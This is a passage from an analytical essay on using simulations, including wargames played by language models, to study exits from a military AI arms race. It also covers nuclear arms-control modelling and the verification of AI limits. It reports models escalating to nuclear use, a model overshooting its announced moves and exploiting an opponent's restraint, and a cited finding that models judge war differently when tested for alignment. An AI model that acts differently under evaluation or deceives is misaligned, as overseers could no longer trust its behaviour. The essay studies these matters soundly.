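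The researchers then score every action, giving −2 to a de-escalatory move, 4 to posturing, 12 to non-violent escalation, 28 to violence and 60 to a nuclear strike. These weights suit a study of danger but are a poor guide to exits, because a nation that makes five de-escalatory moves and one non-violent escalation still has a positive score.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios. Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, even the one that began without a conflict. The models could choose to disarm throughout, and doing so improved a nation's political stability and its influence abroad. The researchers speculate that the models equated military spending with security.

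They call this an arms-race dynamic, but rising capacity does not show that the nations were reacting to one another. Some were told to overturn the world order, which is a reason to arm whatever their neighbours do. Researchers could test this by surrounding one nation with others that always disarm and seeing whether it still arms.

All five models are long out of date. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, but developers have since replaced those too.

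### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model also played itself once. The two sides resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other has 347 warheads and a much larger army.

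In each turn, both players assess the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announce an intended move and choose their actual move, which can be different. Neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen.

The players choose from an escalation ladder of 30 rungs. Eight are concessions, one returns all forces to their positions before the crisis, and 21 apply growing pressure. Payne numbers the rungs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450. The players see the descriptions of the rungs but not the numbers.

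At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung on the escalation ladder, and the game's accident rule, which sometimes pushes a nuclear move further up, raised it to all-out war.

No player chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder, although one was simply to cease military activity and propose a ceasefire. Players returned their forces to the starting positions 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their choices. Otherwise, they de-escalated only by using less force. After a nuclear threat, demonstration or strike, the other side moved down the ladder only a quarter of the time.

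Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules are a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side on the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. A concession therefore always leaves a side with less territory than returning to the starting positions would. A game can end with a knockout, a surrender, mutual destruction or the last turn, but not by agreement. If both sides withdrew, they would start the next turn with the same territory as before.

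Real governments can gain from a settlement by saving money and lives. Payne's results show that the models would not choose to lose a zero-sum contest. They are much weaker evidence that the models would refuse a deal that benefited both sides.

A few games contained long periods of restraint. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis about keeping allies, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game lasted all 40 turns and ended with territory almost even. But GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, because they came to predict that it would not respond in kind.

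In another game, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and Gemini eased off in response. Claude then exploited Gemini's restraint by gradually increasing the pressure, and won.

Announcing intentions did not solve this problem. On the lower rungs, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time, which earned it a reputation for reliability. On the middle rungs, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. The players could not inspect each other's preparations, so the games tested communication without verification.

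### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew in advance, although half of these ended in a knockout well before the deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score was 175 in the games without deadlines, which means moving nuclear weapons forward. In the games with deadlines it was 900, which falls between threatening the rival's cities and giving a final warning before a full nuclear strike.

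| Model | Average rung, no deadline | Average rung, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins do not include games in which a model played itself. A deadline could plausibly have this effect because a losing side with no turns left gains nothing by waiting.

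However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, players were told that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything. In another, they were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The paper also seems to describe earlier runs of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those runs hint that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne gives no figures for them.

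Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other games. The averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

### When the players set their own goals

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version of the game, each side set its own aims and could propose any move in its own words. The players staged some nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways to de-escalate, this time without nuclear demonstrations.

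In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They suspect that escalation comes more from the goals a game sets than from the models. However, they ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs assigned no goals at first and had no menu, and they say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

In the third version, the players still had no menu but escalated anyway, so escalation does not require one. The remaining question is whether a menu can cause escalation when nobody has told the players to win.

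### Asking models about arms control

Payne's game and the one by League and Dawson are about crises, and a state can defuse a crisis without leaving an arms race. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an exit. CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight American and Chinese models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, running each wording five times. In 25 of the scenarios, the model has to say whether a state should cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread.

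The share of answers in which the models refused to cooperate ranged from 41 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 72 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, with GPT-5.2 at 44 per cent. These figures may overstate the models' unwillingness to cooperate, because the models could answer only yes or no. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of the questions, 14 of 24 answers on arms control rejected both yes and no, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

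Conditional cooperation is the basis of verified mutual restraint. Some of the refusals may therefore have been objections to unconditional cooperation. Twenty-four answers are too few to estimate how many, but they show how much information a short list of options can leave out.

The benchmark results also confirm that a model can behave calmly in a crisis without supporting arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, yet it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven. Answers also varied between repetitions, with all five matching for only 65 per cent of the arms-control questions. Meta's Llama 4 chose the option listed second 65 per cent of the time, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

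Jensen and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the model versions they tested. Newer models have since appeared and could well answer differently.

### How models compare with experts

A refusal rate of 44 or 72 per cent is hard to interpret without human answers to the same questions, because experts might refuse just as often. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers and recommend doing so next.

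*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models separately simulated the teams' responses. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario. Payne, summarising the study, adds that the models could not represent meaningful variation in opponents' characters.

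This comparison is fairer than comparing Payne's models with the experts in the CSIS crisis games, because the CSIS experts were urged to be cautious, while Payne's models were warned about the consequences of backing down. But the 2024 study used models as old as Rivera's, so it cannot show whether newer models are still more aggressive than experts.

### Three explanations for escalation

The models' own tendencies are one possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training text, which contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and relatively little about backing down. Payne's results also suggest real differences between models. In the crisis about allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed far below that level of escalation for 40 turns.

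Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Their judgments about war may also depend on whether the models are taking a safety test, according to the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

The prompt and menu are another possible cause. League and Dawson's instruction to Red is the clearest example. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes 4 to 8 percentage points more often when told that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. The country's name had a larger effect. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United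 States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

The umpire's rulings can also drive escalation. In Payne's game, a threat against cities gains less territory before anyone has used a nuclear weapon, so a player who notices this has a reason to use one early. In Rivera and colleagues' study, the umpire was always GPT-3.5, which had the highest escalation scores of the four safety-trained models when it played a nation. If its descriptions of events were also alarming, they could have pushed every player towards escalation. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the umpiring practices of traditional wargames to AI judges.

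Part of the difference between the studies comes from the number of decisions. Models in the benchmark chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers on crises, compared with nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games. But an average game has two players and about 16 turns, which makes about 32 decisions. A constant 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce it in about 48 per cent of games. Goals, rules and the other player's moves would have to account for the rest.

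### An experiment to tell them apart

League and Dawson propose playing one scenario a few hundred times with a single fixed version of one model. Some games would use a menu and others free moves, and some would assign goals while others let the players choose. This would separate the effects of the goal and the menu, but it would leave out the umpire and differences between models. A larger version could vary all four:

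| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Model | Three models from different developers |
| Goal | Chosen by the player; "resolve the dispute on your terms" |
| Moves | Free; chosen from a menu |
| Umpire's rule | The more forceful side gains; both sides gain from an agreement that holds |

These make 24 combinations, so playing each one 100 times would take 2,400 games. The main result should be how often the players reach an agreement and keep it for ten turns, because counting nuclear strikes cannot distinguish an exit from a stalemate. The umpire should also hide which turn is the last, so that a deadline does not affect the result.

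If the models reached agreements at different rates in otherwise identical games, their own tendencies would be affecting the outcome. If changing the goal in the prompt or the menu changed the rate for all three, whichever was changed would be a common cause. Researchers could test the umpire's rule in the same way. They could also give the moves from finished games to several new umpires, human and AI, and see whether their rulings agree.

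Researchers need all 24 combinations because the effect of one cause may depend on another. For example, a menu might lead to escalation only when the goal is to win. With 100 games per combination, they could probably detect a 20-percentage-point difference between two combinations. Comparing all the games that have a menu with all those that don't would give them 1,200 games on each side, and they could detect a difference of about six points.

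Reading the games would be harder than running them. Payne's players wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning in 21 games, so 2,400 similar games would produce nearly 90 million. Researchers would have to read a sample or rely on another AI to summarise the reasoning, and the summaries could add their own biases.

### Can a model stand in for a government?

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would explain only how models behave. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace expert players in matrix wargames, where people propose moves in their own words and argue about what would happen. Human players hold grudges, prefer some colleagues to others and forget things, and even the best-informed expert draws on far less information than a language model. Cohen argues that these traits make a game more like a real conflict because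 real leaders share them.

This objection matters for exits because a government that feels betrayed may refuse a deal that would benefit it. Designers can build some of this sense of betrayal into a game. Payne's players receive a reminder of their rival's worst deceptions, which fades by about 15 per cent a turn, so about half of it is gone after four turns. Grievances between real states can last for decades. A designer has to choose how long a grudge lasts, and that choice may determine whether a simulated truce succeeds.

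Games with human players also have trouble meeting Cohen's standard. A dozen American analysts playing China's leaders bring their own quirks, which may differ from those of the leaders. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be compared with human players, who also have faults. Their AI players err in a different way, by repeating history. In one set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A player like that might sign or break an arms treaty only because the historical states did.

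The models' behaviour matters in its own right if governments use them as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still write the list of options. If that list left out conditional cooperation, a leader might never consider it. Fujimoto and Benz warn that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues review language models in open-ended wargames and call for more research on the models' safety and on how to explain their decisions.

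In a more limited role, models can explore scenarios before people play them. Panda and Reddie think it is a mistake to treat games between models as wargames, but they support using AI to write scenarios, help with umpiring and collect data. AI can also play the opponent in a human game. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, evaluated an AI adversary this way, using a NATO Arctic crisis.

AI models may contribute most to the study of exits by finding weaknesses in draft agreements. Analysts could give two models the text of a cap on autonomy, tell one to cheat without being detected, and run the game several hundred times. Lawyers and engineers could then check any loophole the cheating model found, whether or not a real government would have behaved the same way.

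## How simulations have served arms control, from nuclear weapons to AI

Analysts looked for weaknesses in draft agreements long before language models could help. In the early 1960s they began using equations to assess proposed limits on nuclear weapons, while officials role-played crises. This work exposed faults in several proposals and occasionally changed what the United States built, but there is little evidence that it decided the terms of any treaty. For military AI, an equally hard question is how to check that a rival is obeying a limit.

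### Limits that would have made nuclear war likelier

In the early 1960s two professors drafted a possible agreement for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Each superpower would keep its mobile nuclear missiles inside a zone of 50 by 50 kilometres. Glenn Kent, an American air force officer who later worked at RAND, tested the idea with simple arithmetic, which he describes in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

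Kent assumed that each side would want 300 missiles to survive a surprise attack, so that it could retaliate. Each attacking missile destroys everything within an area of 3.5 square kilometres. If side B fires N missiles into A's zone of 2,500 square kilometres, the share of A's missiles that survives is:

e^(−3.5N/2,500)

If B has 800 missiles, only 33 per cent of A's survive, so A needs 919 for 300 to survive. B then needs about 1,090 in response, and so on without end. Agreeing on equal numbers would not help, because the number of survivors on each side peaks at about 263, when each has 714 missiles, and falls if both build more. For 300 to survive on both sides, the zone has to be larger than about 2,850 square kilometres. Kent found that in a zone of 3,000 square kilometres, the agreement works if each side has between roughly 600 and 1,200 missiles.

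A small zone is easier for inspectors to watch, but this one would have pushed two countries that only wanted to be safe into building without limit. A treaty can therefore be easy to verify and still drive an arms race.

In the 1980s Kent and colleagues at RAND developed a general measure of this danger. They called it first-strike stability, and it is high when neither superpower, in a crisis, would be much better off striking first than waiting and risking an attack. Their formula for what a nuclear war costs a country is:

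cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

Damage is the share of what a country values that the war destroys. The 0.3 reflects an assumption that each side cares more about surviving than about hurting the other. For each country, the analyst divides the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second, then multiplies the two countries' ratios. An index of 1 means striking first brings no advantage, and an index near 0 means the temptation to strike first is very strong.

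Suppose, with invented numbers, that two identical countries have vulnerable missiles. The country that strikes first suffers 60 per cent damage and inflicts 90 per cent, at a cost of 0.63. The other suffers 90 per cent and inflicts 60 per cent, at a cost of 1.02. The index is (0.63/1.02)², or 0.38. If both countries move weapons to submarines, so that the first to strike suffers 85 per cent damage, the index rises to 0.87.

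The total number of weapons does not appear in this formula, because stability depends on how many would survive a first strike. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) concluded that cutting numbers alone does little for stability and may reduce it. For example, a treaty that retired submarines without keeping a larger share of the rest at sea would leave both sides more exposed. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that nationwide missile defences generally reduced stability too. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation that followed a first strike. Kent's group also concluded, but chose not to emphasise, that a country that cheated by hiding extra missiles could make war less likely, because its rival could not target them.

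### Did the models change any decisions?

By Kent's account, his clearest influence was on American forces. In 1964 he studied ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided in light of that study not to spend heavily on such measures. Kent believes the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences codified the same conclusion, though he doesn't show that its negotiators relied on his work.

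Kent's direct attempts to shape arms control mostly failed. In the early 1970s he led an official review of four American options for talks with the Soviet Union. He wrote that none was satisfactory because all four limited the number of missiles and ignored how destructive each one was. The White House shelved the report. In 1983 he helped six members of Congress design a plan to reduce launchers and destructive power together. President Reagan endorsed it, but Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks over new American missiles in Europe, and Kent knows of no treaty that later used the idea. This account relies on Kent's own recollections, but they are easier to believe because he reports more failures than successes.

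Analysts also used such models to check the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the superpowers signed in 1991. The proposed limit was 6,000 accountable warheads, according to a Congressional Budget Office table. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, estimated that even if an attack caught American forces off alert, the United States could still land about 2,500 weapons on Soviet targets. This looked like enough to deter an attack, since the top 1,500 of some 6,000 targets held half the total value. However, the estimate assumed 132 stealth bombers, which Chrzanowski no longer expected the air force to get. Chrzanowski also warned that these models are useful for only a narrow class of questions. Here, the model was used only to test limits that negotiators had already proposed.

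Military planners may have had more influence. In 1996 the US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear strikes, assessed cuts beyond a second START treaty. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) describes the command's leverage over nuclear policy as considerable. But the military deleted large parts of the command's studies before releasing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model changed the American position.

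Governments could also choose whichever meaning of stability suited them. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan administration used the idea to justify trying to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. Soviet negotiators used it to seek limits on the advanced weapons and defences that threatened their missiles. Kent's index at least treats both countries alike, since it gives one figure for the pair.

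### Games in which officials would not escalate

RAND also ran some of the first political-military games, in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these games, while its social scientists held back. So even with human players, the results depended a good deal on who designed and played the games.

A participant in American crisis games of the early 1960s described them in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. Teams of officials faced situations such as an East German uprising that put Western garrisons in Berlin at risk. A control team fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. The organisers of one early game had planned to study events at the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, but after many games they found that hardly anything happened there.

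One participant in the games thought senior officials were too cautious to act recklessly even in a game, and that they expected similar caution from Soviet leaders. But the players came from the United States and occasionally its NATO allies, so the games are better evidence about Western officials than about how the Soviet government would have responded.

One game tested a procedure in which the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had agreed in advance what to do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, the players concluded that the procedure had mainly shifted their argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. A cap on military AI could fail in the same way, with governments disputing which level of autonomy a system had reached.

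The Inter-Nation Simulation, which Harold Guetzkow developed at Northwestern University in the late 1950s, had a more academic purpose. Players ran fictional nations and divided resources between consumption and arms, while formulas calculated the consequences. In a 1963 study, Richard Brody used it to simulate the spread of nuclear weapons and found that two rival alliances lost cohesion as more of their members acquired nuclear weapons. Bremer, in *National and International Systems*, later replaced the players with computer-run rules and created 24 systems of five nations each. Arms races and spirals of conflict emerged from the rules, as they do in the TNO model.

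There is little evidence that these games influenced arms control. A RAND memorandum on crisis gaming suggested that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency might find it interesting. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, asked players how the games had affected them and how useful they were for policy planning. Readers' interest or players' satisfaction would not show that the games had changed a treaty.

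Influence on policy is hard to trace. Accounts differ, for example, on the influence of Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced Kent to arms control. Schelling later said his theories never directly influenced American Cold War policy, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. But an essay in War on the Rocks credits the ideas of Schelling and his colleagues with moving that policy from disarmament towards arms control, partly through close contact with officials. Both accounts could be right if the ideas spread through conversation without anyone acting on a particular model or game.

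Campaigners have used games more openly, and on opposing sides, so a politician who has already decided can find one to cite in support. The Heritage Foundation's *What Nuclear Gaming Tells Us About New START* drew on three games from 2009 to argue that the treaty would probably fail to protect the United States and its allies. The Senate approved New START anyway. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) uses wargames to argue against expansion, warning that it would make American nuclear use more likely and could start an unlimited arms race.

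### Making the first concession alone

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower could start an exit from the arms race by itself. It would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the rival to respond. If the rival did, the next concession could be larger. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Richardson's equations leave out the danger that a rival will exploit restraint. To limit that danger, Osgood proposed that the country keep each risk small and always retain enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

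Psychologists tested the proposal in games based on the prisoner's dilemma, with the experimenter controlling one player's moves. In experiments by Svenn Lindskold and colleagues in the 1970s, announcing and then making conciliatory moves produced more cooperation than copying the other player's last move. The volunteers had little to lose by trusting the other player, so the result is better evidence of how to signal goodwill than of whether a government would take the risk.

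President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the superpowers had signed a ban on all tests except those underground. The sequence fits Osgood's proposal, but the superpowers had been negotiating for years, and this does not establish that Kennedy was following Osgood. Lindskold's experiments came too late to have influenced him. The method can also fail, as it did after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

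### How many inspections are enough?

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because checking for them required inspectors on the ground. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

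Suppose each inspection independently has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The chance that n inspections all miss it is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is about 49 per cent for three inspections and 79 per cent for seven.

Whether 49 per cent is enough depends on what a country could gain by cheating undetected and lose by being caught. If the loss would equal the gain, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 50 per cent. Three inspections fall just short, and a fourth would raise the chance to 59 per cent. If the loss would be three times the gain, the threshold is 25 per cent and two inspections are enough. A harsher penalty can therefore replace some inspections if the other side would impose it.

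The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose half of all violations are impossible for inspectors to find, and each inspection has a 40 per cent chance of finding any one of the others. A single inspection still finds a given violation 20 per cent of the time on average. But three inspections find it only 39 per cent of the time and seven only 49 per cent, and no number of inspections would do better than 50 per cent.

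More inspections also mean more false alarms. If each inspection has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation, a country that obeys the treaty has about a 6 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year with three inspections, and about 13 per cent in a year with seven. A government trying to hold an agreement together has to count these false accusations as a drawback.

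Governments can learn how to verify disarmament by rehearsing inspections. From 2007 Britain and Norway studied whether inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and British officials played inspectors from a non-nuclear state called Luvania. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's nuclear material. The inspectors tracked it through dismantlement with seals and tags. They also used a detector that gave only a simple result and hid the detailed measurements. Seals can show that nobody has swapped an object during an inspection, but they cannot prove that it was a real warhead to begin with. The exercise was preparation for a future agreement, since no treaty yet requires inspections of this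 kind.

### What inspectors could check in military AI

A dismantled warhead stays dismantled after inspectors leave, but software can change within minutes. If a rule required human approval for each attack, an operator could show inspectors a drone that complies, then update it an hour later to attack without approval. The operator could also keep a copy of the prohibited software elsewhere. Even an honest government might struggle to distinguish a military system from a civilian one that runs on the same model.

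Fujimoto and Benz compare verification for military AI to verification for biological weapons, where decades of talks have produced no formal system. They blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the civilian uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be harder still to verify, because software is intangible and develops quickly.

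Computing power is easier to observe. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Chips and data centres would keep records that reveal tampering, and a joint office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it, which is less ambitious but may be easier to accept. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to join.

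Daley mainly worries that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better AI tools would find more violations in the same records but also extract more secrets from them. States would then want to share less, leaving more uncertainty, and opponents of the agreement could demand still more intrusive checks.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research on whether limits on computing power would reduce military risks. They suspect that computing power indicates danger more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this before anyone bases a monitoring system on it. The hypothesis seems more plausible for command software built on large models than for weapons, because a program that lets a drone choose its own targets may need very little computing power.

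The inspection calculations also apply to AI, but nobody has good figures for them. Mock inspections could supply some. One team would try to hide a large training run in a working data centre while another searched the centre's records. Repeating the exercise would show how often the search succeeded and whether some hiding places always worked.

Fujimoto and Benz also want researchers to simulate negotiations between several parties and study how rivals can keep cooperating. AI systems might eventually take part in these discussions alongside scientists, diplomats and military planners. They suggest that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because it fears a machine without compassion more than it distrusts the enemy's officers. That would give both sides a selfish reason to want a cap on autonomy, but it would not help them verify one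 or prevent the shift to larger numbers that the TNO simulation found.

### Five strategies and the premises behind them

Analysts who agree that the race is dangerous still recommend very different policies. Most of the strategies below concern general AI or superintelligence, not military AI alone.

| Strategy | Premises | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated limits | Arms control has reduced earlier dangers; rivals share an interest in avoiding catastrophe; researchers can develop the missing verification tools | Fund that research and begin talks |
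| Threatened sabotage | Whoever had superintelligence alone could dominate everyone; rivals would see it coming; they could disable it | Deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it |
| Mutual restraint and resilience | Advances will be gradual and uneven; threats of attack would make war more likely | Promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with rivals and protect society |
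| Rideout | An all-out race is dangerous; its course is uncertain | Prepare to withstand whatever happens |
| Denial without a treaty | The rivals' aims conflict; China would cheat; nobody can inspect AI properly; the United States and its allies control the key inputs | Restrict those inputs and move as fast as possible |

Fujimoto and Benz argue for negotiated limits but concede that their premise about past success could be wrong. Critics have argued that transparency exposes weaknesses to an enemy, and even that successful arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Fujimoto and Benz recommend developing AI cautiously and continuing to talk if the drawbacks are too great for now.

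Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals recognising the decisive moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr instead expects many small steps that affect some fields years before others. Without an obvious threshold, he argues, each side would watch the other anxiously and might attack by mistake. He also doubts that either side could destroy hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, a point he made earlier with Rehman and Mueller in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

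Kent's work on first strikes supports Mazarr. Nuclear deterrence was most stable when both sides could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither gained by hurrying. A standing threat of sabotage gives an advantage to acting quickly, both for the attacker and for an AI project trying to finish before it is attacked. Dispersing and protecting data centres would reduce that advantage.

Mazarr's strategy is weakest if progress is sudden. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward in November 2026 and now thinks an intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. Mazarr accepts that governments might act on fear of a sudden breakthrough even if progress were actually gradual. Under his strategy, the United States would also keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, so the race would continue under safer conditions.

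*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies on fewer premises, because protection against AI-enabled attacks is useful whether progress is fast or slow. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. In the earlier transition example, halving the risk of war left the chance of an exit within ten years unchanged at 23 per cent, and Rideout would probably have a similar effect.

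Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject negotiated limits. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while China's Communist Party ignored it. In their view, China favours limits because it is behind and wants everyone else to slow down. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record of cheating. That history is a good reason to distrust unverified promises, but a weaker one to reject every agreement, because inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell banned missiles from permitted ones.

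Their case therefore depends mainly on the claim that AI cannot be inspected, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This claim fits poorly with their recommendation of strict controls on chips, cloud access, software and skilled people, because enforcing these means tracking much of what an inspector would want to see. They admit that current controls have gaps, and cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Denial will fail unless governments can close those gaps, and governments that could do so could also verify some limits on computing power.

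Denial does have one real advantage, which is that it does not require China's permission to inspect anything. But Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They don't explain how the rivalry would become safer once it had gone. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section of their paper that contains the verification argument.)

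### Where official talks stand in December 2026

A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Its latest task was to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, in time for a review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but none is in force.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) produces non-binding principles. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

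The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two countries' leaders discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reported in September that nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. They also lack agreed definitions and any means of holding one another to account. The association wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control and technical talks about automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

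There is little public evidence that negotiators in any of these official talks have used simulation to choose terms. Participants in the unofficial Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue have considered counting scenarios to set priorities. Firebreaks would suit a joint game rather well, because officials from both countries could play through a crisis and find out when each of them would want to switch a firebreak off.

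## How far a simulated exit can be trusted

Negotiators would need to know how far to trust a simulation before using it to choose the terms of an agreement. A model is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Validity has four parts, and a model can be strong on one and weak on another.

| Part | Question | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Do the model's parts and links match the world? | Nobody in Richardson's equations can decide to stop |
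| Behaviour | Does the model reproduce past cases? | Richardson equations fitted to one period often fail in the next |
| Robustness | Do the conclusions survive different assumptions? | In Gan's model, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day |
| Purpose | Can the model answer the question? | Payne's game cannot test a deal that benefits both sides, because its rules allow none |

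*Validation And Verification*, a University of Leeds teaching page for researchers, describes a match between a model's output and the real system as the gold standard. Models of exits from a military AI race cannot meet that standard.

### Why nobody can check the prediction

No race in military AI has ended, so analysts have no real exit to compare with a simulated one. Even one real exit would be weak evidence for choosing between models. Suppose two models look equally good, but the first gives a 70 per cent chance of an exit within ten years and the second gives 30 per cent. If the exit happens in that time, the odds favour the first model by only 7 to 3. Four such exits, each from a separate race, would raise the odds to about 30 to 1, but there may only ever be one race of this kind.

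Analysts can instead test their models on older rivalries, some of which ended or paused. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, an arrangement that lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. A good model should reproduce both these cases and races that continued. Analysts need to choose the cases before they run the model, or they may keep only those that fit.

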